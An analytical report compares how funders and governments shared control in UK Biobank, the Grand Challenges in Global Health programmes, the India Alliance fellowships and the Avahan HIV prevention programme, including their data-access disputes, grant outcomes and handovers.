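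The two projects also released their data on different terms. The consortium could post its list of common SNPs for everyone because the list identifies nobody. UK Biobank's half a million medical histories could identify participants, so it has only ever released them to researchers it has approved. This is much more restrictive than the Bermuda Principles.

### Disputes over who may use the data

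Decisions about who may use the data have repeatedly caused trouble. In November 2023 The Observer reported that companies in the insurance business had used the data, despite earlier public assurances that insurers would not get it. UK Biobank replied that those assurances had covered information that identified individuals. Thirty-one volunteers withdrew after the story, and 166 after separate press reports about researchers in China, according to a June report by an oversight committee of UK Biobank (2026). The funders had encouraged researchers in China to use the data, and in 2019 the MRC's executive chair and Wellcome's head of population studies attended a meeting in Beijing for that purpose.

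The Guardian reported in October 2024 that members of a "race science" network had claimed, in undercover footage, to hold a large amount of UK Biobank data. UK Biobank said it had found no evidence of misuse, according to Digital Health's *UK Biobank refutes claim that ‘race science’ group accessed data*. The charity thought the group was most likely using publicly available summary statistics. If so, stricter vetting would have made no difference, because scientific journals require researchers to publish such summaries.

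### The exposures of 2026

Until 2024, approved researchers could download volunteers' records, without names or addresses, to their own computers. Their institutions signed a contract to keep the records secure and delete them when the project ended. Around 1,500 institutions had permission to download, and by 2026 about 700 had failed to confirm that they had deleted the data. Some researchers had also accidentally published volunteers' records when they posted their analysis code on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

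Wellcome had committed £20 million in 2019 to a safer system, an online platform where researchers could analyse the data without downloading them. The four companies in the whole-genome project could use it from late 2020, and everyone else from September 2021. In mid-2024 UK Biobank made the platform compulsory for nearly all new work. But users could still download their results, and UK Biobank had no system for checking whether those files contained participants' records.

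On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that its data were for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found three listings that appeared to offer volunteers' records, at least one apparently covering all 500,000 people. They traced all three to approved projects at Chinese hospitals. In two cases, the scientist in charge said someone outside the project had exported the data through a registered colleague's account. The committee admitted it could do little to check these explanations, and its independent adviser thought UK Biobank might never have noticed the listings without the tip-off.

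Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data, though a contractor it had hired obtained a genuine extract from one seller. UK Biobank apologised, banned the hospitals and wrote to its volunteers. It said it knew of no case in which someone had re-identified a volunteer without that volunteer's help. By 22 May, 158 of the about 425,000 volunteers it could still contact had confirmed that they were withdrawing.

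The committee made nine recommendations, including checks on every download and an audit of deleted data, and UK Biobank accepted them all. The campaign group medConfidential called the review "neither comprehensive nor forensic" in *Biobank’s assurances get broken yet again*. The committee was frank about several failures, but three of its five members were UK Biobank trustees and the other two already sat on one of the charity's governance committees, so UK Biobank was largely investigating itself.

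The closure did more harm to research than the withdrawals. UK Biobank shut the platform to all users on 23 April and stopped running analyses partway through. In *UKB-RAP*, its chief executive, Rory Collins (2026), planned to reopen it in stages from September, at first without letting anyone download results. The reopening was delayed, and on 22 October he said that an outside security firm had passed the platform but that the government and the bodies controlling NHS data had yet to approve its return, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). The staged reopening was under way by December, when the University of Manchester, in *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), invited researchers to hear what they could take off the platform. UK Biobank's *When will there be any new data releases?* (2026) gave the first half of 2027 as the likely date for new data, so any further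 protein results will have to wait until then.

### Who kept control

The drug companies gained no lasting control over UK Biobank. The key funders with representatives on its board are Wellcome, the MRC, Cancer Research UK, the British Heart Foundation and the National Institute for Health and Care Research. Companies sign the same non-negotiable contract as universities. The time limits on exclusive access to the exome and whole-genome data met the public and charitable funders' needs, because the data then went on general release.

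Companies had more influence over what UK Biobank measured. They started the exome project and paid for the protein work. The board could turn down an offer, but it had no comparable sum to spend on something else, such as better data on volunteers' working conditions. It is hard to say how far this distorted the research, because Wellcome and UKRI also wanted genetic data and paid £100 million for whole-genome sequencing.

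The government proved to have the most influence over UK Biobank, even though Ian Murray (2026), in *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons*, called it "independent of government". UK Biobank briefed the science minister about the listings on 20 April. The full board, which includes representatives of Wellcome and the MRC, was told on 21 April, a week after the tip-off. By 23 April the platform had closed at the government's request.

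UK Biobank could hardly have refused, because much of its value comes from NHS records that no funder can replace. According to Digital Health's *UK Biobank to get access to GP patient data for research* (2026), the government had agreed in February 2026 to let UK Biobank's researchers use coded GP records, with NHS England legally responsible for them. The volunteers had consented to this long before. Researchers will get the records only when UK Biobank can check everything that leaves the platform.

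## Grand Challenges in Global Health

Grand Challenges in Global Health began by choosing problems, whereas UK Biobank collected its data first and left researchers to decide what to study. The initiative's scientific board published a list of 14 obstacles to better health in poor countries, such as vaccines that spoil without refrigeration, and invited scientists anywhere to propose solutions. The Gates Foundation supplied nearly all the money, and the NIH contributed officials and expertise.

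Bill Gates announced the initiative at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2003. Planning had begun shortly before, in what the bioethicist Peter Singer remembers as a small unmarked office in Washington. *Grand Challenges* (Singer, 2014) lists the people in the room, including the former NIH director Harold Varmus, his successor Elias Zerhouni, and Richard Klausner and Patty Stonesifer from the Gates Foundation. The head of the NIH was therefore helping to design a privately funded programme before it was announced.

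### From 1,000 suggestions to 43 grants

The Gates Foundation gave the first $200 million to the Foundation for the NIH, a charity that Congress set up to raise private money in support of the agency. The grant fixed the programme's purpose as finding scientific and technical solutions to diseases of the developing world, and nobody outside the Gates Foundation could change that purpose.

Varmus chaired the scientific board that chose the 14 challenges. According to the Gates Foundation's *$200 Million Grant to Accelerate Research on "Grand Challenges" in Global Health*, the board's members included Zerhouni, Anthony Fauci of the NIH's infectious disease institute, and the heads of the US Centers for Disease Control and India's medical research council. Klausner, who ran the Gates Foundation's global health programme, was also a member.

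The board advertised for ideas and received more than 1,000 by July 2003. It looked for innovations that were feasible, would have a global effect and might remove a critical barrier to solving a health problem. That October it published its 14 challenges, six of them about vaccines. Others included disabling the insects that carry disease and breeding a staple crop with a full range of nutrients. At this stage scientists and public officials had most of the power to set priorities, within the limits the Gates Foundation had set.

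Researchers in 75 countries sent more than 1,500 letters of intent, and about 405 teams submitted full proposals by invitation. Seven panels with more than 150 experts judged how likely each proposal was to solve its challenge, based on the technical approach and the team's qualifications and management. According to the Gates Foundation's *Announcement to Awards*, the board's executive committee and staff from the Foundation for the NIH and the Gates Foundation then reviewed the projects and recommended which teams should enter negotiations. The main funder's employees therefore helped choose the winners as well as set the purpose.

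In May 2005 the Gates Foundation raised its commitment to $450 million so it could support more of the good proposals. A month later the initiative offered 43 grants worth $436.6 million, or about $10 million each. At that average, the original $200 million would have paid for about 20. The foundation's budget decision probably did as much to determine who got a grant as the panels' advice on proposals near the cut-off.

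### What the other partners gained

The Gates Foundation contributed $450 million, Wellcome $27.1 million, and the Canadian Institutes of Health Research (CIHR), Canada's public funder of health research, $4.5 million. Of the $481.6 million total, about 93 per cent came from the Gates Foundation, 6 per cent from Wellcome and 1 per cent from the CIHR. The Gates Foundation could have paid for all 43 grants alone.

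In return for these small shares, the heads of both organisations sat on the scientific board, and their staff helped to manage the initiative. Neither head was among the board members named at the launch, so it is unclear how much they influenced the choice of challenges. In the Gates Foundation's *Grand Challenges in Global Health Initiative Selects 43 Groundbreaking Research Projects*, the CIHR's president, Alan Bernstein, said he was particularly pleased that three Canadian teams were taking part. The teams may well have won on merit, but Canada still got a good deal, because one of them, at the University of British Columbia, received $8.7 million, almost twice what the CIHR had put in.

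Canada also learned a method it could use in its own foreign aid. In 2008 it became the first country to propose a similar scheme, and it launched Grand Challenges Canada in 2010. The US Agency for International Development, India and Brazil started their own versions.

The NIH provided scientific advice and administrative support. Having its officials on the board must also have helped persuade leading scientists that the competition was serious. It gave the agency a say over hundreds of millions of dollars of research, although the agency contributed little more than its staff's time.

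### Early objections

Anne-Emanuelle Birn, a public health researcher at the University of Toronto, objected in *The Lancet* in 2005 that the initiative treated health as a matter of "technical interventions divorced from economic, social and political contexts". According to VUMC News' *Grand challenges in global health*, she thought political support for universal public health systems, along with better living and working conditions, might do more good. *A grander challenge*, a later article about Makerere University in Uganda, similarly argued that many cheap, life-saving technologies already existed and that the harder task was to build institutions and train people to deliver them.

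In *2005 World Health Assembly*, a speech to health ministers, Gates (2005) replied that the world had eradicated smallpox without first ending poverty. He agreed that delivery mattered, but wanted researchers to make it easier by designing inventions that were cheap to produce and simple to use. Each team had to plan how to get its product to the people who needed it. The foundation was also spending far more on delivering existing medicines and vaccines than on Grand Challenges. This weakens the charge that it had neglected delivery, though critics could still say that a glamorous competition drew other people's attention away from clinics.

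A different complaint was about the alliance with the NIH. Fitzpatrick, in *Keep Philanthropic Funding Distinct*, praised the Gateses' commitment to global health but wanted charitable and public money kept apart. The launch plan gave some grounds for concern, because the NIH was considering parallel calls for proposals and follow-up grants, which would have spent taxpayers' money on problems that a privately funded board had selected. Zerhouni saw no conflict, calling the initiative "an ideal complement" to the NIH's own work, and the agency kept the right to decide which activities suited government funding. Public officials also had influence over the private initiative, since several board members ran public agencies.

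### The ethics programme

In November 2005 the Gates Foundation gave Singer and his colleagues a grant to run an ethical, social and cultural programme alongside the research. The Human Genome Project had set a precedent by spending 3 per cent of its budget, and later 5 per cent, on such questions. Critics thought its programme was too remote from the science, and James Watson, who had started it, said that "it kept us from being attacked". *Grand Challenges in Global Health* (Singer, Taylor and colleagues, 2007) describes how Singer's team tried to work more closely with the laboratories.

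The advisers offered the research teams help on request, and in the first year they worked with 24 of the projects, which by then numbered 44. The other 20 said they did not need help. One team wanted to test genetically modified mosquitoes in outdoor cages and was considering sites in four countries. The advisers visited Mexico and Trinidad and helped draw up criteria for choosing a site. After the researchers chose Tapachula in Mexico, the advisers worked with them on a plan for involving the local community. For a project that used human embryonic stem cells in China, the advisers helped set up an ethics board with American and Chinese members.

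The advisers could not stop a project and did not want to. They depended on a Gates Foundation grant, and Singer had helped design the initiative. They could readily help improve individual projects, but were poorly placed to argue that the initiative had chosen the wrong problems.

Some of the critics' concerns nevertheless came up in their interviews. Berndtson, Daid and colleagues (2007), in *Grand Challenges in Global Health*, first asked 168 researchers and programme staff what ethical and social issues they expected, then showed the list to 70 experts from developing countries. The experts added gender, corruption and access to health care. The researchers had listed cost-benefit analysis, but the experts asked whether people living on less than a dollar a day could afford the products at all. Several mentioned power cuts and bad roads. These interviews took place in 2006, after the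 foundation had awarded the grants.

### Results after five and ten years

The first grants ran out in 2010. Bill Gates estimated that up to two-thirds had not been renewed or might not be in the near future (McNeil, 2010, *Five Years In, Gauging Impact of Gates Grants*). "We were naïve when we began," he said. He had underestimated how long it takes to take a laboratory result through trials, manufacture the product cheaply and get it accepted in poor countries.

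Some of the projects that lost their funding had failed. One team received about $15 million to build a hand-held laboratory that could diagnose a dozen infections from a drop of blood, but its prototype was the size of a toaster and cost $1,000. Hewlett-Packard dropped out of the project, and a rival began developing paper tests that were expected to be far cheaper. A $20 million project on dormant tuberculosis helped scientists better understand why some carriers fall ill but did not produce a drug.

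Other researchers had done what they promised but still lost their funding. Robert Sievers, a chemist in Colorado, made a dry measles vaccine that children could inhale. The foundation did not renew his grant, because measles was no longer a high priority and an Indian manufacturer was interested. Rafi Ahmed, an immunologist at Emory University, lost his grant because his work on exhausted immune cells had attracted offers from two drug companies and the NIH. The two-thirds figure therefore overstates the rate of scientific failure.

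The effort to develop vaccines that need no refrigeration is the most instructive case. Several techniques worked, but rural clinics would still need refrigerators for their other vaccines, so one or two heat-stable ones would save them very little. The Gates Foundation had itself spent hundreds of millions of dollars improving the distribution of refrigerated vaccines. The critics were largely right here. The board had treated refrigeration as a defect of each vaccine, but the cost came from a supply system that would stay in place even if the inventors succeeded.

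*Gates Foundation scales back 'grand' plan for global health* (Doughton, 2010) reports that several researchers were frustrated that the money had stopped just as their work was becoming useful. Foundation officials answered that they had never guaranteed more than five years. Tachi Yamada, who had succeeded Klausner, said of the early period, "We were giving away money as fast as we could." One scientist wondered what would become of global health research if Gates read a book about global warming and changed his mind. Wellcome and the CIHR had contributed too little to ease that worry, since replacing the Gates Foundation's funding would have required about 14 times their combined contribution.

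The foundation had already changed its approach. In *Training the Next Generation of Global Health Scientists*, Hotez (2008) welcomed its new $100 million programme, Grand Challenges Explorations, which offered many small grants of $100,000 and further money for ideas that showed promise. For the price of one average grant from 2005, the foundation could now try about a hundred ideas. It could also drop weak ideas sooner than under the large multi-year grants, which had made it hard to change course. But $100,000 will not support a team from several disciplines, and some grantees expected their collaborations to break up.

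By the tenth anniversary in 2014, the foundation had spent $1 billion on Grand Challenges programmes. None of the projects had yet contributed significantly to saving lives, according to HeraldNet's *After 10 years, few payoffs from Bill Gates' 'Grand Challenges'*. Gates used the word "naive" four times in his speech. The foundation estimated that 20 per cent of the original projects were on course to have a practical effect, which Gates said was about what he had expected at the start. In *How can philanthropy transform medicine?*, Gates (2014) hoped that this share would be in use and saving lives within another five years.

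Varmus asked at the same event whether the programme had been a success and answered, "We don't know." He urged the foundation to evaluate it critically. *Decade of Innovation* (D'Argenio and Tesfagiorgis, 2016) introduces the foundation's detailed accounts of 14 of the 44 projects. These accounts are useful histories, but they cannot show how the whole portfolio performed. Nobody knows, either, what the same scientists would have discovered with ordinary grants.

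### The Wolbachia mosquitoes

The clearest success so far began with a $7 million grant, less than 2 per cent of the money awarded in 2005. Scott O'Neill, a biologist at the University of Queensland, wanted to stop mosquitoes from spreading dengue, a viral disease that can cause severe fever and bleeding. A female mosquito has to be about 14 days old before she can transmit the virus, because she must first pick it up and incubate it. O'Neill planned to infect mosquitoes with *Wolbachia*, a bacterium common in other insects. The strain would kill females before that age, but after they had laid eggs and passed the bacterium to their young.

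His first strain killed the mosquitoes too quickly. He found another, which turned out to block the dengue virus inside the insect, so the mosquitoes no longer had to die young. *Wolbachia* also spreads by itself, because when infected and wild mosquitoes mate, only infected offspring survive. O'Neill's team tested this in 20-metre cages in Cairns, Australia, before releasing mosquitoes there, and the Australian government began to share the cost.

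Researchers then moved to Yogyakarta, an Indonesian city where dengue is common. *Reduced dengue incidence following deployments of Wolbachia-infected Aedes aegypti in Yogyakarta, Indonesia* compared an area where they had released the mosquitoes with an untreated area across the city. Over two years, hospitals reported 26 dengue cases per 100,000 people a year in the treated area and 79 in the untreated area. But the researchers had chosen the areas themselves, so other differences between the areas might have explained part of the gap.

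A randomised trial addressed that problem. In *Efficacy of Wolbachia-infected mosquito deployments for the control of dengue*, Utarini, Indriani and colleagues (2021) divided a part of the city with some 312,000 residents into 24 districts and released the infected mosquitoes in 12 chosen at random. They then tested people aged 3 to 45 who came to local clinics with fever. Dengue was the cause in 67 of 2,905 patients from treated districts (2.3 per cent) and 318 of 3,401 from untreated ones (9.4 per cent).

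The researchers calculated the protection by comparing the odds that a feverish patient had dengue, which were 67 to 2,838 in the treated districts and 318 to 3,083 in the untreated ones. The odds in the treated districts were 0.23 times those in the untreated districts, a reduction of 77 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 65 to 85). Thirteen patients from treated districts went to hospital with dengue, compared with 102 from untreated ones, a reduction of 86 per cent.

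The trial had no placebo, and it stopped recruiting in March 2020 because of the pandemic, when it had found 385 of its target of 400 dengue cases. Neither weakness could plausibly explain such a large effect. Similar numbers of eligible patients came forward from both groups of districts, and laboratory tests, rather than patients' reports, determined who had dengue.

The Tahija Foundation paid for the trial, so the Gates Foundation cannot take full credit for the result. But the Gates Foundation did support the work when the original idea was failing and O'Neill had to change strains. A grant of $100,000 would probably not have been enough to get him through that period, which is an argument for the large grants the foundation had mostly stopped making. The proof came 16 years after the first award, consistent with what Gates had learned about timescales.

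### The 2024 partnership and its antibiotic consortium

In May 2024 the Gates Foundation, Wellcome and the Novo Nordisk Foundation committed $300 million over three years to research on health in poorer countries. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the Danish company that makes Ozempic and Wegovy, and the company's booming sales had by then made the foundation more than twice as rich as the Gates Foundation. It is contributing $100 million, so the Gates Foundation no longer provides almost all the money. The partnership covers climate and health, infectious disease, and the links between nutrition, immunity and illness.

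At the launch, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the head of the WHO, raised the old objection, telling the donors that the world's health problems are "not fundamentally scientific challenges" but mainly political, economic and social ones (Samantaroy, 2024, *World's Three Largest Health Philanthropies Join Forces in $300 Million Initiative*). The Novo Nordisk Foundation's chief executive, Mads Krogsgaard Thomsen, conceded that three years was a short time and said it would be natural to continue if the early results were good.

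The partners' first joint investment was the Gram-Negative Antibiotic Discovery Innovator (Gr-ADI). Gram-negative bacteria cause many of the most dangerous drug-resistant infections, and few of the drugs in development attack them in a new way. In February 2025, Wellcome's *Philanthropic partnership launches new initiative tackling antimicrobial resistance* announced a $50 million budget and a call for proposals through the Gates Foundation's Grand Challenges platform. By January 2026 the budget had grown to $60 million, which the partners awarded to 18 of more than 500 proposals, according to the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *New global consortium aims to transform antibiotic discovery*.

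The design avoids several difficulties of 2005. The average grant is about $3.3 million, between the old $10 million and $100,000 awards, and the call favoured risky projects that were shorter or cheaper. All the teams must study the same group of bacteria, *Klebsiella*, so that each laboratory's results are useful to the others. RTI International, an independent research institute, coordinates the work.

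Gr-ADI is parallel funding through a single competition. The Gates Foundation's *Innovations for Gram-Negative Antibiotic Discovery* shows that the terms of an award depend on which foundation makes it. Wellcome, for instance, may give a company a convertible loan or ask for a share of revenue if the company could end up selling a drug.

A data-sharing agreement links the projects, and every team must sign it before receiving any money. It requires teams to share results with one another during the work, and more widely once a project ends. This recalls the Bermuda Principles, but with an important concession to industry that lets teams keep the detailed chemical structures of their proprietary compounds secret. Companies would probably have stayed away otherwise, but those structures are also what a rival laboratory would most need to build on a promising result. The grants run for three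 years, into 2029, but the partners' original commitment runs only to 2027.

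## Two partnerships with the Indian government: the India Alliance and Avahan

Wellcome and the Gates Foundation have each worked with the Indian government on a large health programme. Wellcome made the government an equal partner from the start in the India Alliance, which has funded biomedical researchers since 2008. The Gates Foundation designed and paid for Avahan, an HIV prevention programme that began in 2003, and handed it over to the government years later. Both programmes came to depend on government money, so they offer some evidence on whether a foundation should involve the government early or late.

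### The India Alliance's fellowships

Wellcome and India's Department of Biotechnology (DBT) launched the India Alliance on 9 September 2008. The Alliance put its budget at £160 million, half from each funder, and its first phase ran for ten years. The two funders pay into a separate Indian charitable trust, which chooses and pays the fellows. Because trustees are legally responsible for a charity's money, the fellows are somewhat independent of both funders.

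The trust's first chief executive, Anuradha Lohia, had spent her career studying a parasite at the Bose Institute in Kolkata. In *Fun in funding! The Wellcome Trust/DBT India Alliance*, she recalled setting up her laboratory with little money and no mentors. The trust's fellowships give younger scientists an easier start. In 2019 an early-career fellow could receive up to 17 million rupees (about €216,000) over five years (India Alliance, 2019). This covered a salary, a technician after the first year and up to two years' work elsewhere. Intermediate fellows could receive 36 million rupees and senior fellows 45 million, enough for major equipment and several staff. A separate stream for clinical and public health researchers began in 2013.

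Applicants go through a preliminary application, a full application, peer review, shortlisting and an interview. Shahid Jameel, a later chief executive, told DORA (2018), which campaigns for fairer assessment of research, that the Alliance tells reviewers to ignore the prestige of the journals in which applicants have published. It is difficult to know whether they comply. The Department of Biotechnology reported 298 applications for research fellowships between January 2023 and March 2024. The selection committees shortlisted 77 applicants for interview and chose 42, about one in seven of all who applied. Committee members and outside experts review each fellow's progress about halfway through the fellowship and again near its end.

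Fellows have worked on subjects as different as stem cells and nutrition. DBT and Wellcome mostly decided what kind of scientist to support, rather than picking the problems first as the funders of Grand Challenges had, so they had less to disagree about.

### From equal shares to two to one

In October 2025 India's cabinet approved a third phase costing 1,500 crore rupees, about $170 million. DBT's share is 1,000 crore and Wellcome's is 500 crore, according to PMIndia, the prime minister's website. The Alliance can make new awards until 2030–31 and fund them until 2037–38.

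The government had already been paying twice as much as Wellcome since 2019. DBT contributed 728 crore and Wellcome 364 crore to the second phase's budget of 1,092 crore, according to domain-b's *Cabinet approves 5-year extension of biomedical research career programme* (2019). Averaged over the years in which the Alliance makes new awards, the budget has risen 14 per cent, from 218 crore a year to 250 crore, but Indian prices probably rose faster than that between 2019 and 2025.

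The new ratio strengthens the government's position in any dispute serious enough to end the partnership, because DBT can now replace Wellcome more easily. To keep the programme at its full size alone, DBT would have to raise its spending by half, whereas under equal shares it would have had to double it. Wellcome would have to triple its own spending to replace DBT. The new ratio could still give Wellcome more influence for its money while the partnership lasts. If both funders keep strictly to the ratio, each rupee that Wellcome withholds reduces the programme's funding by three rupees, compared with two under equal shares.

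A funder that provides two-thirds of the money does not automatically get an equal share of the votes. When Wellcome announced the new ratio, it described the extra money and three new grant schemes but did not mention any change in how the India Alliance was run.

The programme has nevertheless moved towards the government's aims. The second phase added grants of up to 10 crore for teams working on important health problems in India. The third is meant to match "national priorities" and reach smaller cities, and the government expects 25 to 30 per cent of the collaborative projects to produce technology that works at least in the laboratory. The third phase's list of schemes includes early-career and intermediate fellowships but no senior ones. Wellcome's director of science, Mike Turner, welcomed the new team and clinical schemes in 2019. Wellcome may therefore have wanted the change as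 much as DBT did, and the government's larger share may not fully explain it.

### Results, renewals and late payments

The first two phases had cost ₹2,388 crore and produced 721 grants by October 2025, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Shaping India's Next Frontiers in Science Through Biomedical Research Careers* (2025). There is less evidence of what the money achieved. The Alliance's 2019 presentation listed 720 papers and ten patents, and reported that its fellows' papers were cited more than other Indian biomedical research. It described the assessment as external, although Wellcome staff did the citation analysis. The committees had picked promising scientists, who would probably have been cited more often even without the grants. Comparing the fellows with applicants who narrowly missed an award would be a better test.

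The Alliance also wanted to attract scientists to India and keep them there. About a third of the scientists it had chosen by 2018 came from overseas, according to BioVoice News' *DBT-Wellcome Trust India Alliance celebrates 10 years of enabling biomedical research*. A year later, 35 of 42 former fellows were living in India, and only 5 of 131 current fellows planned to move abroad. The figures are encouraging, but 42 people is a small sample from a programme that had made 351 awards by then.

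In 2023 the funders sought consultants for a new independent evaluation, including a cost-benefit analysis and comparisons with other funders. The India Alliance's *DBT Call for Expressions of Interest* (2023) gave them at most three months. It also said that DBT and Wellcome intended to continue the partnership, so the evaluation was more likely to affect the details of the third phase than whether it went ahead.

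The consultants were also to check whether the Alliance paid its fellows on time, a reasonable worry because DBT had trouble paying scientists on its own schemes. *Dozens of scientists invited from abroad go unpaid* (Mudur, 2022) reported that holders of DBT's Ramalingaswami Fellowships, which bring scientists back to India, had gone months without salaries or research grants. The Wire's *Top researchers face funding delays, lack of clarity on new payment system* quoted a senior scientist who was paying project staff out of his own pocket. The Alliance, by contrast, praised the "flexibility and timeliness of its funding" in the 2023 call. That is its own judgement, but as a separate charity with its own account, it may well have protected fellows from the department's delays.

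It could not protect the programme from a slow renewal. In 2019 the cabinet approved the second phase within days of the new financial year. That phase ended in March 2024, and the cabinet took another 18 months to approve the third, whose budget starts in 2025–26, so neither phase covers 2024–25. Because the two funders match each other's money, Wellcome had to wait too. Jitendra Singh, a science minister, formally launched the third phase in July 2026. According to ANI's *Phase 3 of Biomedical Research Career Programme Launched* (2026), he gave "all credit" to the prime minister, Narendra Modi, whose cabinet had approved it.

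### Avahan's parallel system

In 2006 an estimated 2.5 million people in India had HIV. The virus spread mainly through paid sex and, in parts of the north-east, through shared needles. Avahan aimed to slow the epidemic by focusing on the people at highest risk in six states: Andhra Pradesh, Karnataka, Maharashtra and Tamil Nadu in the south and west, and Manipur and Nagaland in the north-east.

The Gates Foundation built its own system alongside the government's. In each state it paid a large non-governmental organisation, the "state lead partner", to supervise local groups. About 200 local programmes in 82 districts served roughly 200,000 female sex workers, 80,000 men who have sex with men and transgender people, and 20,000 people who injected drugs. People from these communities worked as peer educators, handing out condoms and bringing others to clinics for sexually transmitted infections.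 Avahan also helped the communities organise and respond quickly when the police or others harassed or attacked a member.

The foundation consulted governments but did not wait for them to build the programme. Work began in January 2004 and reached most of the chosen districts by mid-2005, according to *Optimal Allocation of Resources in Female Sex Worker Targeted HIV Prevention Interventions*. By December 2008 peer educators were contacting more than 75 per cent of the estimated number of female sex workers in Avahan's areas every month.

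### Estimating the infections prevented

The best-known estimate is that Avahan prevented 100,178 HIV infections between 2003 and 2008. *Evaluating AVAHAN’s design, implementation and impact*, a commentary on the research, attributes this figure to Ng and colleagues and warns that critics could challenge their methods and data. The estimate is highly uncertain, so its last three digits mean very little. The commentary still calls the wider evidence for Avahan "truly convincing".

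*Community Mobilisation and Empowerment Interventions as Part of HIV Prevention* describes one way to model the infections averted. The model divides the population of each district into groups, such as infected clients and uninfected sex workers, and calculates how the virus spreads between them. The researchers run it once with the increase in condom use that they attribute to the programme, and once without that increase. The difference in infections between the two runs is the number averted. This includes infections averted among people Avahan never reached, because a client who avoids infection cannot infect his wife.

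The result depends heavily on what researchers assume would have happened in India without Avahan. Suppose condom use in a district rose from 60 to 85 per cent. Avahan caused the whole 25-point rise if use would otherwise have stayed at 60 per cent, but only ten points of it if government campaigns would have raised use to 75 per cent anyway. The researchers tried to address this by simulating matched control groups and giving a range of plausible results, but a model cannot replace a real comparison group. Such a group was harder to find because Avahan expanded so quickly that few districts were left waiting to join.

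The foundation did pay for an unusually large set of measurements. Researchers carried out at least two rounds of behavioural surveys and infection tests among the groups Avahan served. *Evaluation of the Avahan HIV prevention initiative in India* reports that clinics saw more than 430,000 people at high risk between 2005 and 2009, and that their rate of diagnosing sexually transmitted infections fell substantially. In 2007, researchers surveyed about 1,600 people who injected drugs in Manipur and Nagaland, and in 2009 they surveyed a similar number. The second group shared needles less often, and people who had been in contact with prevention programmes shared less than those who had not. But both surveys took place years after Avahan began, and people who were already careful may have been more willing to use its services.

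Avahan probably prevented a large number of infections, but the evidence does not establish whether the number was closer to 50,000 or 150,000.

### Handing Avahan to the government

The Gates Foundation planned from the beginning to transfer Avahan to the government. It signed a memorandum with the government in 2006 and a second, which set dates and responsibilities, in 2009. The National AIDS Control Organisation would take over funding and overall management from the foundation, and state AIDS agencies would replace the state lead partners. Mostly the same local groups would continue the work under government contracts.

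*Transitioning a Large Scale HIV/AIDS Prevention Program to Local Stakeholders* (Bennett, Singh and colleagues, 2015) is a study of the transition in the four southern and western states, where the transfer took place in three rounds. The researchers surveyed 80 local programmes just before the transfer and 70 about a year after it, and studied 15 in detail through interviews and group discussions.

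| Round | Share of programmes | Preparation began | Reserves of supplies or cash | Managers who said it went smoothly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 10% | 1–3 months before | None planned | Not surveyed |
| 2011 | 20% | About 6 months before | In two states | 79% |
| 2012 | 70% | About 9 months before | For every programme | 93% |

The first round of transfers went badly. Some peer educators did not know a transfer was happening. The government was supposed to take over in April 2009 but often issued contracts months later, and local groups ran short of money and condoms. Nobody had agreed what the old supervisors should do after the handover. In one state, the government agency told them to stop working with the transferred programmes.

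The foundation then had two years to correct these mistakes before the next round. It appointed transition managers, set aside money for the transfer, and agreed in advance that the state lead partners could continue to help for a year. It also had the local groups adopt the government's reporting forms, staffing rules and budgets before the transfer. Many had to cut salaries, and some lost staff. The government's literacy requirements were a particular problem because they made it harder to employ people from the communities Avahan served.

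The foundation also helped the government prepare for the handover. It paid for technical units that helped the states manage HIV programmes, and Avahan's staff helped write national guidelines for local prevention work. The guidelines therefore already drew on Avahan's experience by the time most of the programmes had to follow them. The Indian government was also unusually ready to take over. It had promised to quadruple its HIV funding, and by 2009 it was supporting about 1,200 prevention programmes of its own.

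### What survived and what shrank

Two of the main services continued at about the same level for at least six months after the transfer. Peer educators contacted about the same share of people at high risk and distributed about as many condoms per person. Many managers thought that government supervision and the use of data had improved.

But 63 per cent of the local programmes had smaller budgets. About 30 per cent ran out of condoms or medicines in the first months, and more than half had problems with cash. More than half of the managers found the government less flexible, particularly when they wanted to move money between budget lines. In the 2012 round, 62 per cent said the punctuality of payments had changed, and none thought it had improved.

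The people who used the services were less positive than the managers. They had lost the general health care that Avahan's clinics used to provide, and thought the programmes now focused too much on HIV testing. Removing the small budget for tea and refreshments did surprising damage to morale. Men who have sex with men and transgender people seem to have fared worst, partly because staff at some government clinics still treated them badly. Earlier research in Bangalore and Mumbai found that these groups cost more per person to reach than female sex workers, so standard government budgets may also have met their needs less well.

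The Gates Foundation noticed that community organising was suffering and paid for three more years of limited support. This was probably worth the money, though its long-term effect is unknown. If strong community groups encourage people to use condoms, as the modellers assumed, the damage from weakening them might take years to show up in infection rates.

Bennett and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their study. They could not compare Avahan's programmes with others because the government took little interest in the evaluation, even though one co-author worked for the department that took the programmes over. They also relied on managers' memories of how things had worked before the transfer. They give no total cost for Avahan or its government-run successor, so readers can't tell from the study how much the government saved by cutting services.

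The biggest problem, interruptions in government funding, also took longer than six months to appear. Ashodaya, a sex workers' organisation in southern India, kept most of its activities going through the transfer and continued to perform well. Then the government stopped paying for prevention programmes from May 2014 to February 2015. *Sex Worker Community-led Interventions Interrupt Sexually Transmitted Infection/Human Immunodeficiency Virus Transmission* records sharp falls in outreach, condom distribution and routine check-ups, followed by a surge of patients with symptoms of sexually transmitted infections. Services recovered after the community lobbied officials and the money returned, but they declined again in 2016 when the government interrupted payments a second time.

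Foundation money had not shielded Ashodaya from every interruption either. In 2006, police harassment disrupted its work for three months.

### Does it matter when the government takes over?

Avahan reached most of its districts within about 18 months, while the Alliance took a decade to make some 350 awards. This difference is weak evidence about government ownership, because a fellowship committee is supposed to be selective and an HIV programme is supposed to reach as many people as it can. The government's own HIV work is a better comparison. By 2009 the government was running six times as many programmes as Avahan, so it could clearly expand quickly once it had decided to. But its big increase in funding came with a national plan that began in 2006, when Avahan was already working in most of its districts. The Gates Foundation probably gained a year or two by going ahead alone, which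 is valuable in an epidemic.

Early government ownership did not noticeably delay the start of the Alliance's work. The drawback appeared 16 years later, when the second phase ended before the cabinet had approved the third. A gap like that does much less harm to a fellowship scheme than it would to a condom supply.

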